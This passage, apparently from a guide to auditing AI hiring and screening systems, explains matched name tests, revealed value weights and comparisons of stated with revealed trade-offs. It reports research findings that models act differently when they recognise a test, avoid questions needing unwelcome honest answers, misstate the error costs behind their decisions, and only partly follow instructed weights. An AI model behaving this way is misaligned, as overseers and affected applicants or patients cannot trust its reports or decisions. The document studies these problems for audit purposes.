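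Changing the cutoff can widen a gap in selection rates even if the system's treatment of names stays the same. Suppose the system lowers an applicant's score by 2 points out of 100 because of their name. If 1% of applicants score within 2 points above the cutoff before the penalty, the penalty creates a gap of 1 percentage point. If the employer moves the cutoff to where 8% of applicants are that close, the gap becomes 8 percentage points. This may partly explain why asking for the top 10% of candidates brought the gap back, though Karvonen and Marks did not establish the cause.

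A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. For these reasons, a result applies only to the model, prompt and kind of job that the auditor tested, and the company needs a new test when it changes any of them.

### Race and class in names

Names can signal class as well as race. In *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class* (2022), Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues asked 11,530 people for their impressions of 1,000 names. On average, respondents associated Black and Hispanic names with less education, lower incomes and a lower social class. The difference between Black and White names shrank considerably but did not disappear when the researchers said the person had an Ivy League degree.

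Choosing names that suggest a higher class doesn't solve the problem, because it can weaken the racial signal. Highly educated Black mothers more often choose names such as Jalen and Nia, and Gaddis (2017) found that people were less likely to perceive these names as Black than names such as DaShawn and Tanisha.

Some evidence suggests that the social class a name signals has little effect on decisions. In *An empirical justification for the use of racially distinctive names*, Butler and Homola ran an experiment with many aliases to test whether people were responding to race or to something else, and defended the use of names. Kline and colleagues compared first names within each combination of race and sex and found no significant differences in contact rates. If employers had been responding strongly to class, some Black names should have had noticeably higher contact rates than others.

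These results concern people, and a language model may have learned different associations. An auditor can repeat the check by comparing names within each group, and can give the applicant's full education and work history so that the name adds less information about class. Whether the name signals race or class makes little practical difference to an applicant who loses an interview because of it. The distinction matters more for the audit report, which should describe the result as an effect of racially distinctive names unless the auditor has separated race from class.

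### What a null result supports

As with decision records, a result that isn't significant may only mean that the sample was too small. The confidence interval shows how large a gap is still consistent with the data. Suppose the hiring company decides in advance that a gap under 1 percentage point is too small to matter. Results with intervals of −0.4 to +0.7 and −1.5 to +1.9 are both non-significant, but only the first supports the claim that any gap is smaller than 1 point. Statisticians call this an equivalence test, and the auditor has to set the margin before seeing the data.

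The auditor can also plant a known disparity to see whether the test detects it. When Vohra and Ravikiran added disparities of 0.50 and 0.25 to one set of rankings, their analysis measured them as 0.48 and 0.19. It could not reliably distinguish planted disparities of 0.10 or 0.05 from zero, so that part of the test could not rule out effects of those sizes.

Their interval for hiring decisions extends at most half a point either way, which excludes a gap as large as the 2.1 points among human employers. But it comes from only twelve applications under different names, with about 600 decisions per racial group across the five models, so a difference of 0.2 points is roughly one decision. The name almost never changed the outcome for these applications, but that is little evidence about applicants closer to the cutoff. The prompts were also minimal, like those with which Karvonen and Marks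 found only small gaps. It remains unknown whether the newer models would treat names equally if the prompts included a company description and a strict quota.

*Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) explains that evidence of discrimination in one relevant part of a racial group is enough to show that discrimination exists, but showing that race has no effect requires evidence about every part of the group. For example, a test that uses only well-qualified applicants could miss that a system accepts weak White applicants more often than equally weak Black applicants.

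### Matched tests and adverse impact

A system can pass a name test and still have an adverse impact. Suppose the hiring company's system ignores names and recommends 60% of applicants with unbroken careers but only 20% of those with a gap. Ten of the 100 men and 40 of the 100 women have gaps. The system recommends 56 men and 44 women, an impact ratio of 0.79, even though swapping the names would not change any recommendation.

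Gaebler and colleagues also found that removing names, pronouns and other obvious signs of race and sex from the teaching applications they studied had little effect on the impact ratios. A simple statistical model could still predict applicants' race and sex quite accurately from what remained. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) reports that, in anonymised résumés written for Singapore, models could infer ethnicity from the languages listed and gender from hobbies. The 18 models gave better outcomes to résumés associated with Chinese and Caucasian men than to those associated with Malay and Indian women.

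An auditor can use details such as a second language to mark an applicant's group, but some of these details are also qualifications. A second language may be useful in the job, so a different score for it isn't necessarily unfair. And with a tool like pymetrics's, which scores the results of games, there may be no name for the auditor to change.

A system can also treat matched applicants differently and still have an impact ratio of 1. Suppose 60 of the 100 women and 50 of the 100 men deserve a recommendation by the company's own standards, but the system takes points off for women's names and ten of the 60 women fall below the cutoff. It recommends 50 women and 50 men, so the impact ratio is 1. Only the matched test would show that those ten women would have been recommended under a man's name.

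## Estimating a system's value trade-offs from its choices

Matched inputs show whether changing one detail changes a recommendation, but not how much of one quality a system gives up to get more of another. The hiring company may want to know how many test points its system trades for a year of experience. An auditor can estimate this by giving the system many choices and finding the weights that best explain them, called its revealed weights. These weights describe how the system behaves but don't show what happens inside it.

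### Fitting weights to choices

An auditor can show a hiring system pairs of invented applicants and have it recommend one from each pair. Test scores and experience need to vary separately. If the applicant with the higher score always has more experience too, the auditor can't tell from its choices which of the two the system rewards. Each pair should also appear in both orders, so that any tendency to pick the first applicant cancels out.

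The auditor then fits a model in which the system chooses better-valued options more often. The usual choice is the logit model, which gives each applicant a value

V = w₁ × test score + w₂ × years of experience

and turns the values into probabilities:

Pr(system chooses a) = exp(Vₐ ÷ β) ÷ [sum of exp(V ÷ β) over all the options]

In words, an option's chance of winning depends on how its value compares with the values of its rivals. The weights w₁ and w₂ are what the auditor wants to know, and β measures noise. When β is small, the system nearly always chooses the better-valued option, and when β is large, its choices are close to random. With only two options, A and B, the formula reduces to

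ln(odds of choosing A) = (V_A − V_B) ÷ β

Suppose the system compares two applicants with the same experience and recommends the one who scored ten points higher 69% of the time. The odds are 0.69 ÷ 0.31, or about 2.2, and their natural logarithm is 0.8. With β set to 1, each test point has a weight of 0.08. If the system also recommends an applicant with two extra years of experience 69% of the time when the scores are equal, each year has a weight of 0.4, so a year is worth five test points (0.4 ÷ 0.08). With 400 answers to each kind of comparison, the 95% confidence interval would be roughly 3 to 7 points. In practice, software estimates all the weights together by finding the values that make the recorded choices most probable.

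Only the ratio of the weights can be estimated from a system's choices. A second system with weights twice as large and twice as much noise would make every choice with the same probability, so an auditor could not tell the two apart by their choices. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) follows the common practice of fixing β at 1 and interpreting only ratios. An auditor who compares the raw weights of two systems may conclude that one puts more weight on test scores when it only answers more consistently.

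If the system always makes the same choice, the best-fitting weight is infinite. Analysts often add a small correction to prevent this. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026), for example, adds a few artificial observations, split evenly between the two options. The correction is reasonable, but it can hide a rule that allows no trade-off. In one version of the hiring system, no test score could make up for a year out of work, but an analyst using the correction might estimate that a year out counts the same as scoring 60 points lower. The auditor should include some extreme pairs, such as a score of 100 with a year out against a score of 20 without one, and check whether the system's choices match the estimate.

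### Error costs and the system's beliefs

Many screening systems decide whether to flag a case, such as a loan application that may end in default. The probability of a problem at which a system starts flagging cases shows how it weighs false alarms against missed problems.

1. Flagging the case is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × the cost of a false alarm.
2. Leaving the case alone is a mistake with probability p, so its expected cost is p × the cost of a miss.
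3. The system should start flagging where the two are equal.

Solving for p gives

threshold = cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

A system that flags a case once the probability of a problem exceeds 0.2 treats a miss as four times as bad as a false alarm, because 1 ÷ (1 + 4) = 0.2. A threshold of 0.5 would weight the two errors equally, and a threshold of 0.1 would weight a miss nine times as heavily as a false alarm.

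Auditors can use this to compare how a system treats different groups. If a lender's system flags applicants from one neighbourhood at a 20% risk of default and applicants from another at 33%, it treats a miss as four times as bad as a false alarm in the first neighbourhood and twice as bad in the second. An applicant with a 25% risk is flagged in the first but not in the second.

Some systems can also refer a case to a person. Yamin and colleagues include this option in their cost function, which adds a second threshold. Suppose a system clears cases below 0.05, flags those above 0.8 and refers the rest. The lower threshold implies that the system treats a referral as 0.05 times as bad as a miss, and the upper threshold implies that it treats a referral as 0.2 times as bad as a false alarm. Together, they imply that it again treats a miss as four times as bad as a false alarm (0.2 ÷ 0.05).

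All these calculations use the system's own estimate of the probability of a problem, which may be wrong. Suppose the lender's records show that the system starts flagging applicants when their true risk of default is 0.2. If the system estimates that risk correctly, it treats a miss as four times as bad as a false alarm. If it overestimates the risk as 0.5, it treats the two mistakes as equally bad but flags the same people. In the first case, the lender would need to decide whether a ratio of four is acceptable, and in the second, it would need to correct the risk estimates.

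The auditor therefore has to measure the system's probability estimates separately from its decisions. Many screening tools output a risk score that can be used as the estimate. With a language model, Yamin and colleagues ask for the probability in one query and the decision in another. They found that random noise that shifted the reported probabilities by about 10% on average changed the median cost ratios by no more than 2.5%. A consistent error would distort the ratios more. If a model reports 0.2 whenever it acts on a probability of 0.3, the auditor will calculate a ratio of 4 when the real one is 2.3.

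### Exchange rates between outcomes

Test scores and error costs are easy to put into a formula, but many options have no obvious measurements. For these, the auditor can give each option a single value, estimated from how often the system chooses it over others. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, did this with 500 short descriptions of possible events, ranging from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty. They asked 23 language models to choose between two events at a time by answering "A" or "B". In most experiments they ran each prompt ten times, and they showed every pair in both orders.

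Their model resembles the logit model but assumes normally distributed noise, and the amount of noise can differ from one event to another:

Pr(x over y) = Φ[(μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)]

Here μ is an event's average value, σ is its noise, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution.

To compare quantities of different things, Mazeika and colleagues fitted the curve a × ln(N) + b to the value a system places on N units of each. If a is the same for two countries' citizens, one life in the first country is worth exp[(b₁ − b₂) ÷ a] lives in the second. GPT-4o's choices implied that about ten American lives were worth one Japanese life.

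That number is uncertain because it depends heavily on the fitted slope. With a slope of 1, a difference of 1.15 between the two values of b implies an exchange rate of about 3 to 1. With a slope of 0.5, the same difference implies 10 to 1. Mazeika and colleagues report that the curves fitted closely and that they dropped those that didn't, but the formula is exponential, so it still magnifies small errors. The choices were also hypothetical. The finding gives a company that hires internationally good reason to run a matched test on nationality, but it doesn't show that GPT-4o would reject American applicants.

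Wang and colleagues made the choices less hypothetical by giving 20 models pairs of tasks and requiring each model to start on the one it chose. In one experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer, and they tended to avoid questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. The estimated penalty implies that models would choose such a question only about one time in seven when it was paired with an otherwise similar one. This result might worry an employer that plans to have a model give feedback to rejected applicants.

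### Conflicts between written principles

Other researchers write situations in which a model cannot fully satisfy two values at once, then see which one its answer favours. Liu and colleagues did this in *Generative Value Conflicts Reveal LLM Priorities* (2025). Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) note in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* that the models in that study shifted from protective values towards personal ones when they could answer freely. An auditor who offers only fixed options may therefore get a different ranking of values from the one users encounter in conversation.

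*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of this kind. Zhang and colleagues looked for situations left unsettled by model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how their models should behave. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of more than 3,000 values and had language models write requests that put each pair in conflict. They also made versions in which the user clearly leaned towards one value. This produced more than 410,000 scenarios, which they narrowed to about 300,000 distinct ones.

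Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. For each scenario, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it), which the researchers used to score all twelve answers. They counted a standard deviation of 1.5 or more across the models as high disagreement. More than 70,000 scenarios showed substantial disagreement across most models.

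Disagreement between models often pointed to a problem in the rules. Zhang and colleagues checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's specification. All five failed in 1.1% of randomly sampled scenarios, and in 5.1% of scenarios where they disagreed strongly with one another. In one such case, about charging different prices in richer and poorer regions, one answer stressed social equity and another stressed the market. The specification's instruction to be objective didn't settle the question.

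If a company's hiring policy tells a system to reward experience and also to give newcomers a fair chance, an auditor can write applications in which these goals conflict and see which candidates the system chooses. When several systems given the same policy choose differently, the company probably needs to clarify the policy before it can check whether any of them follows it.

Zhang and colleagues also counted how often each model expressed particular values. Claude models more often expressed ethical responsibility, Gemini models emotional depth, and OpenAI's models efficiency. These counts show differences in emphasis, but they don't show how much of one value a model would give up for another. They also rely heavily on Claude 4 Opus, which was one of the twelve models tested. It wrote about a third of the scenarios, created the scoring scales and identified the values in the answers.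 The specification checks used three judge models, and each pair agreed on only 68% to 77% of answers. An auditor who uses a model as a judge should have people score a sample of the same answers.

### Honesty and kindness in feedback

An auditor who has a theory of how people make a particular trade-off can estimate something closer to true weights. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, used a psychological model of polite speech. In their test, someone has baked a cake and asks a knowledgeable friend how it tasted. The language model is given the friend's true rating, from one to five stars, and picks what the friend would say from eight options: four descriptions and their negations (such as "not amazing").

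The model of polite speech is a version of the logit model:

Pr(saying u) ∝ exp{α × [w_inf × information + w_soc × kindness + w_pre × impression]}

Information is how well the remark conveys the true opinion, and kindness is how good an opinion the listener will infer from it. Impression is how well the remark shows the balance of honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to project. The parameter φ describes that balance and runs from 0 (all kindness) to 1 (all information). Higher values of α mean less noise, the opposite of β.

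The estimate also depends on what the model believes the words mean. A model that says "not amazing" is being blunt if it takes the phrase to mean "terrible", but kind if it takes it to mean "quite good". Murthy and colleagues therefore asked each model separately whether the friend thought the cake fitted each description.

The weights moved in sensible directions. Models that reasoned before answering projected more concern with information, with φ about 0.2 higher than for models that didn't. Instructions to be informative, or to make the listener feel good, shifted the models' weights much further than the same instructions shift people's. Among people in the original study, φ was 0.49 for those trying to be informative and 0.37 for those trying to be kind. Murthy and Qian (2025) write in *Using Cognitive Models to Reveal Value Trade-offs in Language Models* that a simple prompt can change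 a model's values drastically. A company that rewrites its prompt therefore needs to estimate the weights again, just as it needs to repeat matched tests.

The fitted weights predicted answers that Murthy and colleagues had held back with an average squared error of 0.03, compared with 0.06 for randomly chosen weights. Random weights are easy to beat, so a tougher test would compare the three-part model with a simpler rule, such as always choosing the most literal description. The method can weigh only the goals that the researchers put into it, so if a model's answers mostly reflect a tendency to avoid negative words, the formula may count that tendency as kindness.

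An auditor could adapt the cake test to rejection emails by telling the system why an applicant was rejected and asking it to choose among explanations that vary in frankness. The weights estimated from its choices would show whether it sacrifices accuracy to be pleasant, which matters because applicants can't easily detect a false explanation.

### Predicting new behaviour

Software can fit weights to any set of choices, even random ones, so the auditor has to check whether the weights predict choices that were not used to estimate them. Hua, Engels and colleagues (2026) did this in *Brief explorations in LLM value rankings*, using 43,960 of the scenarios from the specification study. They treated each scenario as a contest between two values and gave every value a single strength, using the form of the two-option logit model known as the Bradley–Terry model. They added a term to account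 for questions worded to favour one side. They then fitted the strengths to 90% of the contests, predicted the winners of the rest, and repeated this with 50 random splits.

The rankings predicted 62.4% of the unseen contests for o4-mini and 88.1% for Grok-4, where guessing would get 50%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was near the top at 85.6%, and GPT-4o was near the bottom at 63.9%. A low figure may mean that the ranking is wrong or that the model has only slight preferences. If a system picks one option 62% of the time in every pair, even someone who knew its exact weights could predict only 62% of its choices. The auditor can tell these explanations apart by repeating the same questions and checking how often the system's answers match.

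Hua and colleagues also tested four of the more predictable models in longer conversations, where an AI agent probed 20 pairs of values. For each model, the rankings predicted the model's choices better than chance, especially when the gap between two values was large. But the researchers had picked pairs with large expected gaps, which makes prediction easier. In another test, they rewrote borderline requests to appeal to a model's highest-ranked values, and this generally didn't make the model less likely to refuse. Refusals may follow something closer to a fixed rule, which a list of weights would not capture.

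Slama and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, asked whether preferences measured in one setting predict behaviour in another. Five leading models chose between 72 entities that could receive donations, two at a time. The resulting rankings matched the models' direct rankings closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.92. The researchers then tested four kinds of behaviour in separate queries:

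| Behaviour | Result |
|---|---|
| Advice on which of two entities a user should donate to | Correlation with the ranking of 0.94 to 0.98 in all five models |
| Refusing to give that advice | More refusals for less-preferred entities in all five models |
| Accuracy on reading questions when a right answer would earn the entity a donation | Slightly better for preferred entities in two models, worse in one, no clear effect in two |
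| Success on longer tasks using software tools | No significant effect in any model |

The strong result for advice is not very surprising, because recommending a donation is almost the same choice as stating a preference. Accuracy differed by less than one percentage point between the most and least preferred entities. The tests on longer tasks were too small to rule out an effect of that size.

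Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, found an even sharper divide between the outcomes models choose and how well they work for them. Their estimates of seven models' preferences predicted 94% of unseen choices. They then told the same models that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's essay, grant abstract, incident report or translation won a competition. Work done for a highly ranked outcome beat work done for a low-ranked one in 51.2% of comparisons, which is no better than chance. Urging the models to do well produced the better piece 76.8% of the time, so the judges could detect extra effort.

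These results limit what we can infer from revealed weights, but they matter less for screening than for other uses. A hiring system's recommendations are themselves choices between applicants, so the weights only need to predict more recommendations of the same kind. The auditor should fit the weights to applications in the company's usual format and hold some applications back to test the predictions. Using weights from abstract questions about fairness to predict whom the system will recommend would require much stronger evidence.

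### Systems without a stable trade-off

A more basic objection is that a system may have no stable trade-off to estimate. The logit formula always returns weights, even if the system's priorities change from one run to the next.

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) provide the best evidence that a single ranking with the same kind of noise on every item doesn't explain models' choices. They tested seven downloadable models on jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. Each task had 50 items, and the models compared every pair in both orders under four wordings. Under such a ranking, if A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, A should beat C at least 70% of the time. The models broke this rule more often than noise could explain, even when the wording and order stayed the same.

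Some answers formed cycles. In dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit, GPT-OSS 20B chose a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but chose the old woman over the athlete. Chawla and colleagues propose that a model switches between several rankings, each internally consistent. If a system uses the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B equally often, it chooses A over B two-thirds of the time, and likewise B over C and C over A. A mixture of rankings often predicted unseen answers better than a single ranking did.

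If a hiring system treats a year of experience as worth two test points in half its runs and ten in the other half, a single estimate between the two describes none of its decisions. The inconsistency would itself be a fairness problem for applicants, because two people with identical applications could get different results depending on the run.

However, the evidence that a model holds several sets of values is weaker than the evidence that it is inconsistent. Explaining the model OLMo 3 7B's answers about which US city has more people took the equivalent of nearly five rankings by Chawla and colleagues' measure. That question has one right answer, so the extra rankings probably reflect gaps in the model's knowledge. Some of the apparent disagreements over values could also have causes unrelated to values.

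Numerical judgements have similar problems. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) studied six models' estimates of how much a person would value various flights, apartments and hotels. For each model, no single set of values could reproduce all of its answers.

Larger models look more consistent in some tests. Mazeika and colleagues found that circular preferences made up less than 1% of the sampled triples in the largest models, and Wang and colleagues also found fewer circles in more capable models. These findings are compatible with Chawla and colleagues' results, partly because that study used a stricter test. If A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 90% of the time and A beats C only 70% of the time, the preferences break the rule without forming a circle. Mazeika and colleagues' formula can fit some of these cases by giving events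 different amounts of noise, though it can't produce a circle. Mazeika and colleagues' list also contained many easy comparisons. A model that ranks a gift of $10 above an asteroid strike may still be inconsistent about two similar job applicants.

Changing the order of the options can distinguish indifference from inconsistency. When Mazeika and colleagues offered GPT-4o a choice between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. In both orders, it chose the money when the amount was $10,000 and the car when the amount was $1,000. Averaging the two orders treats the $3,000 choice as a tie, which is reasonable. They found similar values when they changed the language, punctuation, wording or labels of the questions, but they ran those checks only on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

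An auditor of the hiring system can combine these checks by repeating a sample of pairs, reversing their order, rewording the prompt and estimating the exchange rate separately under each condition. If a year of experience is worth between four and six test points every time, and the estimate predicts held-back choices about as well as the system's own repeated answers do, the company can reasonably use five as a summary. If the figure ranges from one to fifteen, the auditor should report that range and tell the company that its system has no settled exchange rate between experience and test points.

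## Testing whether a system can state its own trade-offs

Estimating a system's weights from its choices takes hundreds of test cases, so most people who want to know the weights will ask the system. A recruiter at the hiring company, for example, can ask how many test points a year of experience is worth and get a number in seconds. The auditor has to check whether that number matches the weight the system acts on, such as five points for a year of experience.

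### Four levels of self-description

A system can describe a trade-off in more or less detail, and a more detailed description is easier to prove wrong.

| Level | What the hiring system might state | How the auditor can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the values in conflict | Skills and experience both matter | Vary each one and see whether recommendations change |
| Ranking them | Skills matter more than experience | Compare the ranking with the revealed weights |
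| Giving relative weights | A year of experience is worth ten test points | Compare the figure with the revealed exchange rate |
| Predicting a changed case | This applicant would have advanced with two more years | Add two years to the application and resubmit it |

Almost any language model can manage the first level, because hiring advice often mentions balancing skills with experience. A ranking takes more knowledge but is still vague. If a year of experience counts for five test points, the test usually decides the outcome among applicants who differ by up to 50 points and four years, but experience usually decides it among those who differ by up to 50 points and 20 years. The company needs the third or fourth level to know whom the system will recommend.

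AI systems can have trouble naming even the main reason for a single choice. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had four families of LLMs choose between pairs of drugs, policies or software products. Each option had four attributes, such as safety and efficacy, rated low, medium or high. The LLMs also named the attribute that had mattered most. A logit model fitted to earlier choices predicted 80.4% of new ones, but the attribute it identified as decisive matched the one the LLM named only 61.0% of the time.

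Some of those mismatches are weak evidence against the models, because two attributes can matter almost equally. In the quarter of cases where the top attributes were closest in importance, the models named the wrong one 42% of the time, compared with 11% in the quarter where they were furthest apart. Freedman and Toni therefore took 314 mismatches and removed each attribute in turn. Removing the attribute identified from past choices changed the decision in 59% of cases, while removing the one the model had named changed it in 36%. The models almost never named an irrelevant attribute, such as the symmetry of a drug's packaging, so their answers weren't arbitrary, but the attribute they named was often not the best explanation.

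### Comparing stated weights with revealed weights

To test a system's stated weights, the auditor:

1. estimates the revealed weights from the system's choices
2. asks for the stated weights in a separate session, several times and in several wordings
3. works out which cases the two sets of weights would decide differently
4. runs those cases and counts how often each set predicts the decision.

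The sessions have to be separate because a model can read its earlier answers. Gu, Wang and Han (2025) warn in *Alignment Revisited* that a model asked about a principle and then given a scenario in the same chat often gives an answer that fits the principle, which hides the inconsistency the auditor is looking for. A model could also infer its trade-off weights from the choices it has just made, as any observer could.

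Both halves of the test must also measure the same thing. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), a study of how people judge AI responses, compared the qualities people called important with the responses they preferred. The two were almost unrelated when the researchers measured those qualities by features of the text, but positively related when they measured them by other participants' perceptions. If the hiring system states a weight for "relevant experience" and the auditor varies total years of work, the stated and measured weights may differ only because relevant experience and total years of work are different things.

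The third step matters most, because stated and revealed weights often lead to the same decision. Suppose a lender's system states that a missed default is ten times as bad as a false alarm, but acts as if it were four times as bad. Under the stated ratio, it should flag applicants whose risk of default exceeds 1 ÷ (1 + 10), or about 0.09, but the revealed ratio gives a threshold of 0.2, as in the earlier example. Under either ratio, the system would clear an applicant with a risk of 0.05 and flag one with a risk of 0.5. The decisions differ only for applicants whose risk is between 0.09 and 0.2.

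If 60 of the lender's 1,000 applicants are in that range, the stated ratio correctly predicts 94% of decisions but gets every informative case wrong. If those 60 have an average risk of 15%, about nine applicants whom the lender expected the system to flag will default, which the lender might overlook if it is satisfied with 94%.

The auditor should add more cases in the middle of the range, around 0.14, because a noisy system's decisions are close to random near its threshold. If the system clears 35 of 40 such cases, the stated ratio describes its decisions poorly. If it flags about half of them, its real ratio is probably around six. The auditor must select these cases using the system's own risk estimates.

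The same method works for exchange rates. If the hiring system states that a year of experience is worth ten test points but acts as if it were worth five, the mismatch shows up in pairs where one applicant has an extra year of experience and the other scored between five and ten points higher.

### Self-reported costs in medical diagnosis

Yamin and colleagues made this comparison for four diagnosis tasks: structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in infants. They tested GPT-5 with high and minimal reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-4 Scout. They gave each model a description of a patient, and it could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer the decision. In separate queries, they asked the model how bad a miss, a false alarm and a deferral were relative to one another, both for the task in general and for particular patients.

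The models often exaggerated, and all of them tended to rate a miss as worse, relative to a false alarm, than their decisions implied. The table shows how often each set of costs, combined with the model's probability estimates, led to the decision the model made.

| Model | Stated costs, in general | Stated costs, for the patient | Revealed costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 28.0% | 82.2% |
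| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 57.9% | 74.6% |
| Llama-4 Scout | 54.8% | 60.4% | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 32.4% | 73.1% |

Asking about a particular patient improved Llama-4 Scout's results and worsened DeepSeek-R1's. For Llama-4 Scout, the revealed costs described its decisions only slightly better than the stated costs did, and neither described them well.

The revealed costs have an advantage in this comparison because the researchers fitted them to the same decisions. That can't explain gaps of 50 percentage points or more, since the fitting could adjust only two ratios. On the diabetes task, revealed costs matched 98.6% of the decisions of GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, while its stated costs matched none. A match rate that high can occur because a model defers almost every case, as some did in some settings, which makes its decisions easy to predict.

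The wording of the question may have encouraged this. The prompt asked whether the model could make a decision, and the researchers treated "no" as a deferral. The model could have answered based on its confidence alone, without accounting for the cost of deferring. When asked for its costs, it might also have recommended costs for doctors to use instead of reporting the ones behind its own decisions. Even if those recommendations were reasonable, a hospital that relied on them would still be wrong about how the system makes decisions.

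Giving the models a probability also changed their revealed costs. The models became more decisive, even when the probability was their own earlier estimate. GPT-5 with high reasoning then matched its newly estimated costs in 100% of cases. A company that adds a risk score to its prompt may therefore change its system's trade-offs without meaning to.

### Instructing a system to use given weights

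A company that dislikes how its system weighs different errors can specify other weights in the prompt. Yamin and colleagues tried this, then re-estimated the weights implied by the system's decisions. They measured progress toward the specified weights on a logarithmic scale. If a model treated a miss as twice as bad as a false alarm and the prompt told it to use a ratio of eight, ending at a ratio of four would count as halfway, and ending at one would count as moving in the wrong direction.

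The models usually moved towards the target, but often stopped short or overshot. GPT-5 with high reasoning was the most likely to land close to the target, but it still moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning did so in 25% of settings, and DeepSeek-R1 did so even more often.

The researchers also predicted how much each instruction would reduce the total cost of the model's errors. Predictions that assumed full compliance had a correlation of 0.56 with the actual reductions. The correlation rose to 0.91 when the predictions used the costs the model had really adopted. Most of the shortfall in the first correlation therefore came from models only partly adopting the instructed costs.

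Instructions work even less reliably when a model must balance many values. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, put each model's own ranking of 16 values into its prompt before giving it moral dilemmas. A few models followed their rankings more closely as a result, but many followed them less closely, including all the Claude models tested. An employer that writes "treat a year of experience as worth five test points" into a prompt has documented a policy, but the system may not follow it.

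### Testing reports against planted weights

An auditor can normally only estimate the weights a system uses. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) set the weights themselves. They invented 100 shoppers with famous names, each looking for one kind of product, such as Macbeth choosing a condo. Each shopper had five random weights between −100 and +100 for attributes such as ceiling height, so Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones.

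The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each shopper, without showing the models the weights. The models learned the weights well, as those estimated from their new choices correlated with the planted ones at 0.84 and 0.87. In separate sessions, the models reported how heavily they weighted each attribute. The researchers then trained the models on correct reports for half the shoppers and tested them on the other half. They also tested the models on 100 new shoppers with no planted weights, for whom the models had to rely on what they had learned before the experiment.

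| Correlation between reported weights and weights in use | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Planted weights, reports from the original model | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Planted weights, reports after learning the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Planted weights, after training on correct reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Existing weights, before training on correct reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Existing weights, after training on correct reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

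The original models in the first row hadn't learned the planted weights, so they had to guess from common sense. They did little better than chance, so such guessing can't explain accurate reports of the planted weights. The last two rows suggest that the training improved more than the reporting of planted weights. The highest correlation the researchers had seen for people reporting their own weights was about 0.80.

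These results look much better than those from the diagnosis study, but a correlation of 0.75 could come mostly from correctly reporting whether each attribute counts for or against an option. When weights are spread evenly between −100 and +100, a model that correctly reported only the sign of each weight would have a correlation of about 0.87. The hiring company already knows that its system gives test scores a positive weight. It needs to know how large that weight is relative to the others, and a model could do well on this test while getting the ratio between two weights badly wrong.

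The row for the original models suggests a useful control for an audit, which is to give another model the job advertisement and ask it to guess the hiring system's weights. If the guess is as close to the revealed weights as the system's own report, the report adds nothing to a common-sense guess.

### Introspection or stored self-description

Researchers disagree about why such reports are accurate. A model might introspect, examining the process that produces its decisions. Or training on Macbeth's choices might have separately taught it to choose low ceilings for Macbeth and to describe him as someone who likes them, in which case it could repeat the description without examining anything. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

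In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) set two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. The model's report must depend on internal states that cannot be inferred from the input alone, and the model must represent something about those states, not just use them. For example, a model uses its internal states to judge whether a film review is positive, but that would not count as introspection. They credit Plunkett and colleagues with strong controls against guessing from the input, but note that stored self-knowledge could still explain the results.

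Their own experiments concern other tests of introspection. In one, models had to predict labels derived from their own internal states, and simple classifiers given only the input did just as well. In another, models had to detect when researchers had altered their internal states. Four open-weight models often reported an alteration when only the prompt was unusual.

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked for evidence inside the model. They repeated the shopper experiment with Qwen3-32B, a publicly downloadable model, and saved copies of it during training. In an early copy, the choices correlated at 0.82 with the planted weights, but the reports correlated at only 0.25 with the choices. In a later copy, the correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83, although the model had never trained on reports. The researchers then built 32 pairs of models,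 with one model in each pair that reported accurately and one that didn't, and measured how far the same internal components drove both the choices and the reports. On a similarity scale with a maximum of 1, the accurate models averaged 0.34 and the inaccurate ones 0.08.

In these models, at least, a shared cause seems to produce both the choice and the report, which is evidence that the models didn't learn the two entirely separately. This doesn't meet Singh and colleagues' second condition, because two tasks can draw on the same stored preference without the model representing anything about its own state. The two research groups disagree partly because they use different definitions. Atkinson and colleagues also found that scores overlap between groups of models, so their method can distinguish the groups but can't certify a particular model. They suggest that an accurate model with a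 low score might be a "correct confabulator", which gives true reports for the wrong reasons.

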